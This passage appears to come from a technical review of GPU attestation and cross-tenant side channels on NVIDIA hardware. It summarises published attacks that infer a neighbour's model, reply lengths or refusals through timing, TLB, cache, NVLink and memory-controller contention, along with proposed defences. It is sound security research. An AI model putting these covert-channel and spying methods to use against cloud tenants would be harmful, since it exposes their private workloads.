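The policy should state the expected number of devices and reject reports that share an identity. Otherwise, a verifier could approve every report it received even if one GPU had sent none.

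False alarms also become more common as systems grow. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 0.1% chance of failing attestation for a harmless reason, such as a memory repair that the driver doesn't recognise. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8% for a server with eight GPUs and 1 − 0.999⁷² ≈ 7% for a rack with 72. Operators of large racks will need a quick way to isolate one failed GPU, or there will be pressure to loosen the policy.

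### Attesting a whole cluster

An attestation report on the platform doesn't cover everything that later runs on it. In C8s, each pod normally has its own confidential virtual machine, which the CPU measures at startup. The pod downloads its container image afterwards, so the measurement doesn't include the image.

Asad and colleagues describe two ways to control which image runs. The measured settings can list the permitted images, which gives the strongest guarantee but requires new settings whenever the list changes. The settings can instead include the customer's public key, so that the pod accepts only images the customer has signed. Customers can also encrypt their images, which hides the contents from unapproved machines but doesn't prove to a verifier which image is running.

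The certificate service is also the cluster's verifier and key broker. It releases a secret only if three conditions hold:

- The virtual machine's measurement is on the approved list and its firmware meets the minimum version.
- The container image is authorised.
- The policy for that secret allows this combination of machine and image to have it.

In the default arrangement, the model's owner keeps the key in its own separate service, which checks the pod's evidence independently and encrypts the key so that only that pod can read it. An attacker who takes over the cluster's certificate service would therefore get only the encrypted key. In the fallback arrangement, the plaintext key passes briefly through the certificate service's protected memory, where such an attacker could read it.

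When the cluster is first set up, its operator checks the certificate service's evidence by hand, and the service then checks everything else. Clients can repeat the check on the service themselves. However, they can see only the current and previous lists of approved software, so an operator could briefly approve a malicious program and later remove the trace.

The C8s paper comes from Confidential.ai, the company that develops C8s, and describes a design without measuring its performance or testing it against attackers. Asad and colleagues also write that pods inside one confidential virtual machine can share a GPU through time slicing, MPS or MIG, but NVIDIA's documents exclude MIG and, as of August 2025, MPS.

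### Attesting what a model is and does

A regulator may want to know which data a company used to train a model, or whether the model achieved its advertised test score. The GPU's report doesn't include this information. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests such properties. The system runs an operation, such as training or evaluation, in a confidential virtual machine with an H100. It then hashes the inputs and outputs and includes the hashes, together with the GPU's evidence, in the CPU's signed report. A regulator can verify that a particular model achieved a given test score without seeing its weights.

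Large datasets are a difficulty, because they often don't fit in protected memory. The program reads records from the host's disk in random order, and the host could change a record between an initial check and its use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results modulo a large prime q:

H = ∏ h(dᵢ ∥ i) mod q

Here dᵢ is record i, and ∥ joins the record to its position number. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't change H. If the host swaps two records, each is joined to the wrong position number and H changes.

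The researchers measured how much of the total running time the extra work took.

| Operation | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters | 0.01–5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–2.3% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.9–11.2% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% |
| Single prompt | 46–66% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4–38% |

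The low figures for training, fine-tuning, evaluation and data preparation are for datasets held in protected memory, and most of the high ones are for datasets on disk. Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds, which adds little overhead in training but a lot when the other work on each record takes only 4 milliseconds. The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, although the highest results for MMLU and the chat session are slightly above that.

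Hashing the model takes most of the extra time for prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model of about 15 gigabytes took 27 seconds to hash. At that speed, one terabyte of weights would take about half an hour, so a provider would want to hash them once and reuse the hash for many prompts. Producing the CPU's and GPU's evidence took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds, which suggests that hourly platform checks would add very little time to a long-running job.

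The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay the evidence undetected. The proof assumes that the hardware is sound and treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover an attempt to swap the GPU. It also doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks.

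The evidence shows which program processed which data, but not whether the data was suitable. If a company fine-tunes a medical model on a dataset full of errors, PAL\*M will correctly attest that it used that dataset. Someone the regulator trusts still has to examine the data and publish a hash of an approved version for comparison.

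## Timing leaks between tenants who take turns on one GPU

When tenants share a GPU by time slicing, only one runs at a time, so a spy program has to infer what its neighbour did by timing its own work. The length of its wait shows how long the neighbour's turn lasted. Slower memory accesses can show that the neighbour pushed some of the spy's entries out of the caches and TLBs. The attacker records these signals for known programs, then looks for the closest match to the neighbour's.

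### From performance counters to ordinary clocks

Early attacks relied on performance counters, hardware tallies of events such as cache misses. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) described what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between programs on one GPU. In one, the victim trained a small neural network while the spy ran hundreds of short kernels on the same compute units. The spy could see counts only for its own kernels, but the victim's competition for caches and memory changed those counts.

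The researchers varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. A classifier trained on such recordings identified the size with an F1 score of 86.6%. The attacker had to know which program the victim was running and have recordings of it at every candidate size, and learned only the size of the input layer. The two programs ran at the same time, as MPS allows, so the experiment didn't demonstrate an attack between tenants taking turns.

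The paper also describes a simpler leak. Any program could check how much GPU memory was free, and the changes over time identified which of 200 websites a browser was showing, with about 90% precision. The researchers tested defences on 50 websites, where guessing would give 2% precision. Reporting free memory only in steps of 8 megabytes cut the precision to about 7%, and steps of 4 megabytes with a limit on the number of queries cut it to about 4%. They expected similar limits to work for performance counters but didn't test this.

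NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Junyi Wei and colleagues got round the restriction. According to Kim and colleagues, Wei's team installed an older, unpatched driver in a virtual machine and read the counters from there. Another virtual machine on the same GPU was training one of three neural networks, and the readings revealed some of its hyperparameters, the settings that define a network and its training. Taking turns on the GPU let the spying virtual machine sample the counters more often. Mohammadi and colleagues instead describe the leak as delays and leftover register states when the GPU switches programs, but Kim and colleagues are more specific about the method.

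*Leaky DNN* exposed a weakness in the fix. The restriction is in the driver, so it does little to stop a tenant who can choose which driver to run. More recent attacks don't need the counters.

### Measuring the length of a neighbour's turn

TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, an attack by Kim and colleagues, needs only the timing functions in NVIDIA's CUDA library, which any program can call. The attacker launches a kernel that runs an empty loop on a single GPU thread. It does almost no arithmetic or memory access, so it barely competes with the other tenant's program and takes nearly the same time on every run. If a run takes unusually long, the GPU probably switched to another program partway through.

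NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed how long a turn can last, so the researchers measured it. They lengthened the loop in small steps while a neighbour ran matrix multiplications of about 1.8 milliseconds each. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took as long as they did on an idle GPU, but loops of 2.1 milliseconds or more took about 2 milliseconds longer. The GPU was ending each turn after roughly 2 milliseconds, so a longer loop had to wait for the neighbour before it could finish. All three GPUs they tested had the same limit.

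Let d be the loop's normal duration, k the number of times the GPU interrupts it, and v the length of the neighbour's turn. Each interruption adds about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead, so

measured time ≈ d + k × (v + 0.2 ms)

A loop of 2.5 milliseconds is long enough for exactly one interruption. If the spy measures 3.2 milliseconds, the neighbour's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. By launching the loop thousands of times in a row, the spy records the neighbour's turns in order. Longer loops work less well because each measurement mixes several turns. The record is also noisier when the neighbour's kernels exceed the time limit, because the GPU splits them and the spy may measure either part.

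To test the attack on AI training, the researchers used 20 image-recognition models from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families and three consumer graphics cards, the RTX 2080 Ti (Turing), RTX 3080 (Ampere) and RTX 4090 (Ada Lovelace). On each card, they ran the spy alongside each model for 100 passes through a set of 4,000 images and trained a classifier on the recordings. They then recorded 50 new passes per model and tested whether the classifier could identify which model was running.

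The F1 averaged 94.40%. It was 94.80% when the victim trained on the same images the attacker had used for profiling, and 94.00% when the images were different. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's data, but needs a list of candidate models and a chance to profile each one on the same type of GPU. The researchers used the same standard PyTorch training program throughout, and they report no test in which the victim chose a different batch size, which could change the length of its turns.

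Other programs on the GPU make the attack less accurate. On the RTX 4090, the researchers added one, two or three copies of a benchmark program, both while profiling and during the attack. The table shows the F1 for each combination.

| Extra programs while profiling | One during the attack | Two during the attack | Three during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
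| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

The attack depends less on how many extra programs are running than on whether that number has changed since profiling. It works as well with three during both profiling and the attack as with one during both. It did worst when the attacker profiled with one running and then attacked with three. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's monitoring tool to check how busy the GPU is and adjust, but they give no results for this. The tests were also fairly easy for the attacker, because every extra program was a copy of the same benchmark and the victim trained on the images the attacker had used for profiling. Real tenants' workloads would vary more.

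MPS lets CUDA programs run at the same time instead of taking turns, but graphics programs can't use it, so they still take turns with the CUDA programs. With MPS on, the spy was 93.56% accurate at identifying which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying, compared with 92.11% under ordinary time slicing.

Kim and colleagues propose several defences but test none. Restricting the timing functions or making them less precise would hinder this version of the attack, though a spy might find another clock. Monitoring for unusual cache activity would probably miss the attack, because an empty loop causes so little cache activity. An operator could instead look for programs that keep launching kernels of identical length, or vary the limit on a turn so that the spy's loop no longer fits.

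They also suggest giving every program turns of equal length, using the replicas in NVIDIA's Kubernetes plugin. This needs testing, because replicas don't guarantee a share of the compute time. Even equal turns would hide a program's behaviour only if the GPU stayed idle whenever a program finished early, which would waste the capacity that sharing is meant to save.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. For highly sensitive work, it recommended MIG or confidential computing. Confidential mode needs a whole GPU, so using it means not taking turns with other tenants. MIG prevents this attack if the spy is in a different partition, although partitions have leaks of their own.

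### Traces in the cache

The L2 cache can show how the neighbour used memory, which the length of a turn doesn't. The GPU clears its small L1 caches whenever it switches programs, but not the L2 cache. In a conventional cache attack, the spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads mean someone else's data has replaced the spy's.

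A spy who times reads on a GPU can mistake a memory read for a cache read because the chip keeps changing speed. On an RTX 3080 at full speed, a read from the L2 cache takes about 530 clock cycles. At roughly a quarter of that speed, a read from the much slower GPU memory takes about the same number. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem with an instruction, introduced with NVIDIA's Ampere generation, that discards cached data without saving it to GPU memory.

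The spy can detect its neighbour's cache use without a clock. It writes a new value over an old one, waits for the neighbour to take its turn, then discards the cached copy and reads the value again. If the neighbour's data pushed the new value out of the cache, the GPU had already saved it to memory, and the spy reads the new value. If the neighbour left that part of the cache alone, the discard destroys the new value and the spy reads the old one.

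The researchers counted how many of the spy's entries had gone from each part of the cache, from none to seven. Recording only whether a neighbour had touched each part wasn't useful, because a typical neighbour touched nearly all of the cache during a single turn. A classifier using these counts was more than 98% accurate at identifying which of 50 websites a browser was showing, on each of three consumer cards. When they trained it on one computer and tested it on another with the same GPU model from a different brand, it was still 97.7% accurate. A week later, after the websites had changed, its accuracy on the RTX 3080 had fallen to 82.4%.

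The attacker needs to run a program on the victim's computer and to profile the same GPU model and browser beforehand. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the attack on neural networks, so their work shows that traces survive a change of turn, but not how much those traces would reveal about an AI model. They propose disabling the instruction in hardware, placing data in memory less predictably, or clearing L2 at every change of turn. They expect clearing L2 to add limited overhead because turns change only every few milliseconds, but they didn't measure it.

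### Spying on another virtual machine through the TLB

In those experiments, the spy and the victim ran under the same operating system. Jin and colleagues put them in separate virtual machines on an NVIDIA A10 and gave each one 8 gigabytes of the GPU's memory through vGPU. This matches a product that Microsoft Azure rents out. The attacker controlled only their own virtual machine, which Jin and colleagues assumed was already running on the victim's GPU.

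The attack targeted the A10's shared last-level TLB, which has 256 sets of eight entries each. The spy accesses enough of its own memory to fill every set, waits for its next turn on the GPU, then accesses the same addresses again and times them. Each entry the victim has displaced causes a slow page-table lookup. From these delays, the spy learns roughly how many entries the victim used in each set, but not the victim's addresses or data.

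Several features of vGPU made this hard. Under vGPU, CUDA hands out memory only in 2-megabyte pages, and with pages of that size a single TLB entry covers 32 megabytes. To fill any chosen set, the spy would need

32 MB × 8 entries × 256 sets = 64 GB

The A10 has 24 gigabytes of memory, and a virtual machine usually gets between 4 and 12. Jin and colleagues found that memory allocated through a graphics interface comes in 64-kilobyte pages, even when a CUDA program uses it. With these pages, each entry covers only 1 megabyte, which reduces the requirement to 2 gigabytes.

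Because the tenants take turns, the spy also has to detect when its own turn has ended, which it does by watching for a sudden gap in its clock readings. A victim drawing graphics touches almost every set in one turn, so the spy has to count displaced entries, as in the cache attack. The cache's contents affected the timings, so the researchers cleared L2 before each wait. One round of the spy's work took about 0.1 milliseconds, well within the shortest turn they measured, which lasted about 1 millisecond. Programs on vGPU used the same virtual addresses on every run, which helped the researchers by making the patterns more consistent.

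To identify web pages, the researchers recorded 100 visits to each of 100 popular websites in their own virtual machine and trained a classifier on the recordings. On 20 new visits per site in the victim's virtual machine, the classifier was right 91% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. It recognised 44 of the sites every time, but recognised two of them only 45% of the time. It tended to confuse related sites, such as outlook.com and live.com. In a second experiment, the spy detected where an opponent was hiding in the game *Counter-Strike 2*, using patterns the researchers had worked out for each map beforehand. They didn't test the attack on AI models.

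The researchers ran both attacks on their own server and also checked conditions in commercial clouds. Azure and Vultr appeared to use vGPU's default best-effort scheduling, under which the length of turns varies. Recordings on Azure and Alibaba Cloud had little background noise, which the researchers attributed to GPUs having fewer tenants than CPUs and to customers giving up expensive machines quickly. Switching to equal-share or fixed-share scheduling makes the length of turns nearly constant, which should thwart a spy that only measures turns, but the victim would still leave traces in the TLB.

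Jin and colleagues suggest two new TLB designs, one that gives each tenant separate entries and one that fills entries partly at random, but neither can be added to existing chips. NVIDIA could also clear the TLB after every turn, but they think this is probably too slow for production because every program would have to rebuild its translations each time. Tenants could hide their access pattern by also accessing random addresses, or they could pause or move when they detect frequent TLB misses on their own memory. The paper doesn't test any of these defences.

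NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep the findings confidential, then lifted the embargo on 21 March 2025 after deciding that the leak was not a bug. It promised better TLB isolation only for newer architectures, so customers who rent a share of an A10 probably won't get a patch. Their options are to accept the leak, add their own noise or rent a whole GPU.

### Recognising a known model and learning an unknown one

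TIMESLICE-SANDWICH reports a high F1 for identifying which of 20 models a neighbour is training. Its classifier always picks the most likely of the 20, even if the neighbour is a company training its own design, so the score does not show that a spy could identify a model outside that set.

Suppose the spy shares a GPU with 100 tenants, one after another, and 10 of them are training a model on the list. At the average recall of 94.5%, the spy identifies about nine of the ten. It wrongly matches each of the other 90 to a model on the list, so only about 9% of its answers are correct. To avoid this, the spy needs a reliable way to answer "none of these". Zhang and colleagues call this the major challenge in using their own attack beyond a fixed list of websites, and leave it out of their study.

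An attacker who correctly identifies which of 20 equally likely models the victim is running learns only log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, and the designs of all 20 are public. None of these attacks recovered the victim's trained weights.

Some evidence suggests that turn lengths could reveal more than a model's name. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern was longer. Adding batch normalisation, an extra step after each layer, lengthened it again. An attacker might learn to infer layers from such differences, much as *Leaky DNN* used counter readings to infer settings. Testing this would mean training a classifier on some designs and using it to describe others it had never seen, which Kim and colleagues didn't try.

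## Timing leaks between GPU partitions and between separate GPUs

After researchers showed that tenants who take turns on a GPU can spy on one another through timing, NVIDIA recommended Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into partitions that run side by side. A spy in one partition therefore cannot time its neighbour's turns or detect the neighbour displacing its cache lines. Researchers have nonetheless found timing leaks between partitions and between separate GPUs, each through a resource that both tenants still share.

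### The TLB that partitions shared

In its MIG manual, NVIDIA promises each partition "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system", but the manual's list of separate parts doesn't include the TLBs. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) measured the TLBs of an A30 and an A100, first on the whole GPU and then inside partitions. The last-level TLB had the same size and structure in both cases, and tests with two partitions confirmed that both used all of it.

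The researchers used this to build a covert channel. The last-level TLB on these GPUs has two halves, and the sender floods one half to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The receiver keeps timing reads of its own memory. A read takes less than 850 clock cycles if its translation is still in a TLB and more than 1,250 if the GPU has to look it up in the page tables, so the receiver can tell which half the sender flooded.

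They also tested the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider that rented out MIG partitions. They opened several accounts until three of them were on the same A100. With the sender's and the third tenant's partitions otherwise idle, the channel carried 31,360 bits per second with 0.23% errors. When the third tenant trained an image-recognition model, the speed barely changed. When the sender's own partition trained one, the speed fell to 25,420 bits per second and errors rose to 0.47%.

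A passive spy learned much less. By watching the first 30 seconds of training, the researchers identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks the neighbour was using. After start-up, a spy can observe little because ordinary programs rarely use the last-level TLB. The smaller TLBs above it can cover up to 64 gigabytes of memory, and no partition had more than 40.

Zhang and colleagues also built a guard program that runs in a spare partition and floods the TLB when it detects unusual activity. It disrupted the channel without slowing another tenant's training, but it occupies a partition that the operator could have rented out. A full fix needs new hardware. Gu and colleagues report in *Behind Bars* that, according to NVIDIA, Hopper GPUs mitigate the TLB channel, so the channel mainly concerns customers who still rent partitions of Ampere GPUs.

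### Memory barriers on Hopper

Gu and colleagues then looked for leaks on the H100. They confirmed that a program in one partition can't displace another partition's data from the L2 cache, but found that memory barriers have effects across partitions. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. The researchers believe that a barrier in one partition triggers work in the L2 banks of all the others. When a neighbouring partition launches kernels continuously, one kind of read takes about 0.7% longer on average. A spy can detect this small slowdown because the read time is normally very steady.

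Victims rarely use barriers on purpose, but every kernel launch on a Hopper GPU triggers them. GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, launched about 19,000 kernels to answer one prompt. A classifier trained on three-second recordings of the spy's read times identified which of 20 models was running, with an average F1 score of 94.28%. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the spy inferred the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

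That precision depends on the victim answering one prompt at a time. If the server batches several prompts, the spy may see when each reply ends but not which prompt it belongs to. Other tenants also add noise. As a covert channel, the leak carried at most 1,570 bits per second, and about half that when two more programs were each launching 3,000 kernels per second.

On the A30 and A100, kernel launches did not trigger barriers that crossed the boundary, so this way of spying on a language model did not work. Hopper therefore introduced a new route between partitions, although it also closed an earlier one if NVIDIA is right about the TLB. The researchers suggest hiding the signal by issuing random barriers from a second partition, or by merging a program's work into fewer, longer kernels. They did not test either defence, and the second would be difficult for programs that rely on NVIDIA's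 closed-source libraries.

### Page migration on the GH200

In October 2026, Nazaraliyev and colleagues described two more ways to leak information between partitions, this time on the GH200. The first uses the shared counters that the driver uses to choose which pages to move into GPU memory. Each counter covers a 2-megabyte range of main memory. When a counter reaches 256 reads, the driver moves the 64-kilobyte page that the GPU read last.

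The GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32. When a set is full, a newly active range takes over a counter, and the old range's count is lost. Two programs can use this to communicate. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the last few reads. To send a 0, the sender does nothing during the pause, so the page moves to GPU memory. To send a 1, the sender reads from enough other ranges to take over the receiver's counter, so the page stays where it is. The receiver then times one more read to find out where the page is.

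This channel carried 8,500 bits per second. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second, but it also raised the error rate to about 5%, which leaves roughly 11,000 reliable bits per second.

The second route is the shared driver. It handles page faults and requests to move pages one at a time from a single queue, so a request takes longer when a neighbour is keeping the driver busy. The spy measures the delay by counting how many reads it can make before its page moves, normally 20 to 30. A sender can transmit 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors by keeping the driver busy. However, the channel was unstable in tests, and only about half of the runs succeeded.

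### What the GH200 spy learned

The driver's delays also let a spy identify the victim's language model. The researchers recorded 100 runs of each of 20 models on one research platform, and their best classifier identified the model with an F1 of 93.7%. When they trained a classifier on that platform and tested it on a GH200 from the cloud provider Lambda, which had a different driver version, accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The 72% figure is probably closer to what an attacker would get without access to the victim's type of set-up.

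The researchers also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, using Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 20 short prompts. The average error was 4.6 tokens. The paper presents this partly as a way to learn prompt length, but the estimate covers the prompt and reply together. The prompts were only 8 to 18 tokens long, while the replies were 9 to 128. The error is small for the total, but the estimate is of little use for finding the length of such short prompts. The test used held-out recordings from the same collection and assumed that the victim processed one prompt at a time.

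The spy could even distinguish programs that didn't use the GPU, with accuracy reaching 89% across a set of standard CPU benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a lock that the driver needs before it can read a process's memory map. They say the lock delays a page move when another thread of the same process is changing its memory. The measurement is more convincing than this explanation, which doesn't account for how a different tenant's process would delay the spy.

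The counters themselves reveal less. A spy watching them could tell which of ten small programs was running, with an F1 score of up to 94.5%, but only after the researchers had changed those programs to keep their data in main memory. A model that reads only from GPU memory wouldn't use the counters, though it would still use the driver.

### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA did not consider the findings a security issue. It called the leak coarse and argued that tenants who distrust one another don't share NVLink.

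The attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues doesn't need the spy and the victim to share an NVLink connection, because the contention is in the counters and the driver. They add that tenants on servers with several GH200s could affect one another through the driver without sharing a physical link.

None of the experiments recovered a prompt, a reply or any weights, but the researchers outline a more precise attack that relies on several 64-kilobyte pages sharing one counter. A spy with a page in the same 2-megabyte range as the victim's data could bring the counter close to 256, let the victim run, and count how many more reads it takes to move the page. They estimate that this would reveal the victim's number of reads to within 5%, but they present it as future work.

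NVIDIA is therefore right that the demonstrated leak is coarse, but it could still be harmful. A company may want to keep secret which model it uses. Operators also sometimes send different kinds of question to different models, so the choice of model can reveal something about the user's prompt. MIG also fails here to stop one tenant from affecting another, which is its purpose.

A lasting fix would give each partition its own counters, which requires new hardware, and isolate the driver's work for each tenant. vGPU provides some of that isolation, but not on the GH200. Attacks are also difficult to detect. Some defences look for them in the GPU's performance counters, but MIG divides those between partitions, so a tenant's own counters are unlikely to reveal an attacker in another partition. The researchers suggest monitoring all partitions from the host.

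### Links to the host and between GPUs

Partitions also share the PCIe link to the host. A spy can send data across the link and measure how much a neighbour's traffic slows the transfer. Researchers have used this to pass data between virtual machines that share a GPU. Gu and colleagues note that other devices on PCIe add noise to the measurements, and that the victim has to move a lot of data, for example by training a model or swapping weights in and out of GPU memory. A model that fits in GPU memory and only answers prompts barely uses the link.

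Partitions also share less obvious parts of the GPU. *Veiled Pathways*, published in 2024, describes covert channels between partitions, including one that uses changes in the clock frequency of GPU memory. Dividing the memory between tenants doesn't stop this channel, because the signal is in the frequency, not in the data. The paper also reports leaks through the GPU's video and image engines.

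Tenants who rent separate GPUs do not run on the same chip, but NVLink may connect the GPUs in a server. On NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs, a program on one GPU can allocate and read memory on another. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) that this data is cached in the L2 of the GPU that holds the memory, not the GPU that reads it. A spy can therefore fill part of the victim's cache from a different GPU, wait, and then time its reads to see which of its data the victim has displaced.

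Two cooperating programs sent 3.95 megabytes (about 32 million bits) per second this way with 1.3% errors, thousands of times faster than the channels between partitions. The researchers also identified which application was running on the other GPU and the number of neurons in one layer of a small neural network. The attacker needs permission to use memory on the victim's GPU. Users may have that permission on a research server where many people can reach every GPU, but a cloud customer whose virtual machine contains only its own GPU shouldn't.

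Later attacks didn't need the victim's cache. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), a sender and a receiver on two V100 GPUs communicated through contention on the NVLink connection between them. Neither program needed special privileges. The receiver timed small transfers, reading slow ones as one bit value and fast ones as the other, and the sender transmitted the message "Hello,NVLink!" this way.

*NVBleed* (2025) used both timing and NVLink's performance counters to leak information between GPUs, on a DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The timing channel carried about 70,000 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate. The attacks could also identify which applications were running on another GPU and which 3D character it was drawing. The character attack also worked between two virtual machines, which is evidence against the assumption that NVLink never carries traffic from tenants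 who distrust one another.

All three studies used GPUs older than the A100. Contention is harder to create on faster links, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues doubt that an attacker could easily saturate the GH200's 900-gigabyte-per-second connection between CPU and GPU. Operators can also prevent contention between tenants by keeping them off the same NVLink connections. Blackwell's NVLink encryption doesn't prevent it, because encrypted traffic takes up just as much of the link.

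### Separate GPUs, one memory controller

The main-memory channel that Song and colleagues described in November 2026 works without NVLink or a shared GPU. Other components could have caused the slowdown, so the researchers ran control experiments.

In the first test, the victim's GPU wrote to memory regions of different sizes at a constant 4 gigabytes per second. When it reused a small region, the spy's reads took close to their normal time. When it spread the same traffic over a large region, the reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer. The delay levelled off once the region reached about 24 megabytes. Address translation might explain the delay better than bandwidth alone, which stayed constant, because a larger region needs more translations than the IOMMU's cache can hold.

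To test this, the researchers switched the IOMMU's translation off and then back on. They measured the signal by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reading taken while the victim is active is higher than one taken while it is idle. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The AUC was at least 0.87 with translation on, 0.57 with it off, and 1.00 after they turned it back on. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the IOMMU, but weaker evidence that page-table reads are the exact cause, because turning off translation changes other things too and the researchers couldn't observe those reads directly. They couldn't repeat the test on the other two machines because they didn't administer them.

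The contention appears to occur at the memory controller. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, the spy's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. They took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when it used the other one.

### What the spy could learn from main memory

The shared controller is a slow covert channel. The researchers sent 512 random bits at 20 bits per second without an error, and repeat tests at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, the error rate was about 9%.

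The spying attacks targeted language models that kept part of their weights or working data in main memory, as operators do when a model doesn't fit on the GPU. The spy timed each burst of activity and converted its duration into a reply length, after calibrating on an earlier run of the same model. This method produced the rank correlation of 0.99.

Several limitations make this result less alarming. The researchers set the length of each reply. When the model decided when to stop, with a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. Requests also had to be a couple of seconds apart, because the spy couldn't separate overlapping replies. The failure rate of about a third on fresh victim processes comes from only nine attempts. Even when the attack worked, on most models it sorted replies into short, medium and long no more accurately than a simple measure of how busy the victim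 was. The host's memory also had to be under load. An attacker can create that load, but the operator could notice its effects.

Detecting refusals depended even more on the victim's model.

| Victim model | Balanced accuracy on refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.955 on one process, with 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.65 and 0.82 on two processes; a third failed |
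| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Chance on one process; two others failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | No signal, because it answered prohibited requests at full length |

The figure of 0.955 is therefore the best case, from the smallest model.

The production serving system that resisted the attack combined the model server vLLM with LMCache, which moves the KV cache to main memory. The AUC was between 0.495 and 0.497 in all four set-ups tested, including one with 48 requests at a time. Traffic peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second, but it came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with almost nothing in between. In separate tests with artificial traffic, the researchers found no leak when the average was below about 2 gigabytes per second.

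Burstiness is a plausible explanation, but the production test also ran on a different machine from the successful attacks on reply length. In the artificial tests, steady traffic was much easier to detect than bursts with the same peak, but it also moved about six times as much data. When the averages matched, the difference was small. The result is somewhat reassuring for operators who keep the KV cache in main memory, but not for those who stream model weights from there. SGLang, another serving system, leaked reply lengths with a correlation of 0.996 when it streamed weights this way.

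### Two defences that worked

The first defence is to put tenants on different memory controllers. On one machine, this lowered the AUC from 0.955 to 0.551, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The server must have more than one controller, and the operator must know which controller each GPU and buffer uses.

The second defence is to make the victim write to the same amount of memory whatever it is doing. Song and colleagues tested this against an attacker that tried to tell a small memory region from a large one and could retrain after the defence was in place. The attacker's balanced accuracy was 0.96 without padding, 0.70 when the victim padded the region by 64 megabytes, and 0.47 with 256 megabytes.

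This test doesn't show that padding would hide the length of a reply. The length attack measures how long the activity lasts, so the victim would probably have to keep writing after the reply ended. The researchers also warn that a constant region isn't enough by itself, because the spy can still detect changes in bandwidth. They did not measure how much padding would slow a real service. Separate controllers are the stronger defence because they remove the contention.

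### How to find the next channel

An auditor can look for further channels by tracing a request from the program to memory and back, listing every component it uses, and crossing out only those that tests have shown to be separate for each partition. A vendor's description isn't enough, as the TLB case showed. The list should also include commands that act on the whole chip, because barriers on the H100 can still affect other partitions even though its L2 cache is properly divided.

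The two tests for each remaining item are whether one tenant's use slows down another's and whether the victim's normal work uses the item enough to notice. The table applies both tests to the channels above.

| Shared item | Between two partitions | Between two GPUs in one server | What the victim does that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | Shared on A30 and A100 | Separate | Starts a machine-learning framework |
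| Memory barriers | Cross the boundary | Separate | Launches kernels, on Hopper |
| Page-migration counters | Shared on GH200 | Separate | Reads main memory from the GPU |
| GPU driver | Shared by containers | Shared by containers | Launches kernels, allocates or frees memory |
| PCIe | Shared | Separate links, which may meet at a switch | Trains, or swaps weights |
| NVLink | Not tested here | Shared if the tenants' GPUs use the same links | Moves data between GPUs |
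| Host memory controller | Shared | Shared unless the operator separates them | Writes steadily to main memory |

Giving each partition its own driver through vGPU would add another shared component, the manager program beneath the drivers, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues suspect that the delays might reappear there. They cite MIGraine, a newer attack that uses page faults to spy across partitions, even when each belongs to a separate vGPU.

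Customers can use the last column to judge which channels matter. A company that runs a small model entirely in GPU memory exposes little through PCIe, the migration counters or the memory controller. But if it rents a partition of an H100, a spy can still see its kernel launches, and it can't serve the model without launching kernels.

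## Whether an attacker can steal model weights or prompts

The spies in the timing experiments learned which model a neighbour was running, roughly how long its replies were and sometimes whether it had refused a request. It seems a short step from there to stealing the model. The claim that a co-tenant can steal the weights through a side channel rests on four premises:

1. The co-tenant and the victim share some hardware.
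2. The victim's use of that hardware depends on the values of its weights.
3. The channel is fast enough to carry a whole model.
4. The attacker can decode the signal into weights.

Tenants share some hardware in nearly every rental arrangement, since even those with a whole GPU each may use the same memory controller. But the signal an attacker can measure through that hardware rarely depends on the weights' values, so claims that it can be used to steal the weights usually fail.

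### Why timing shows shapes but not values

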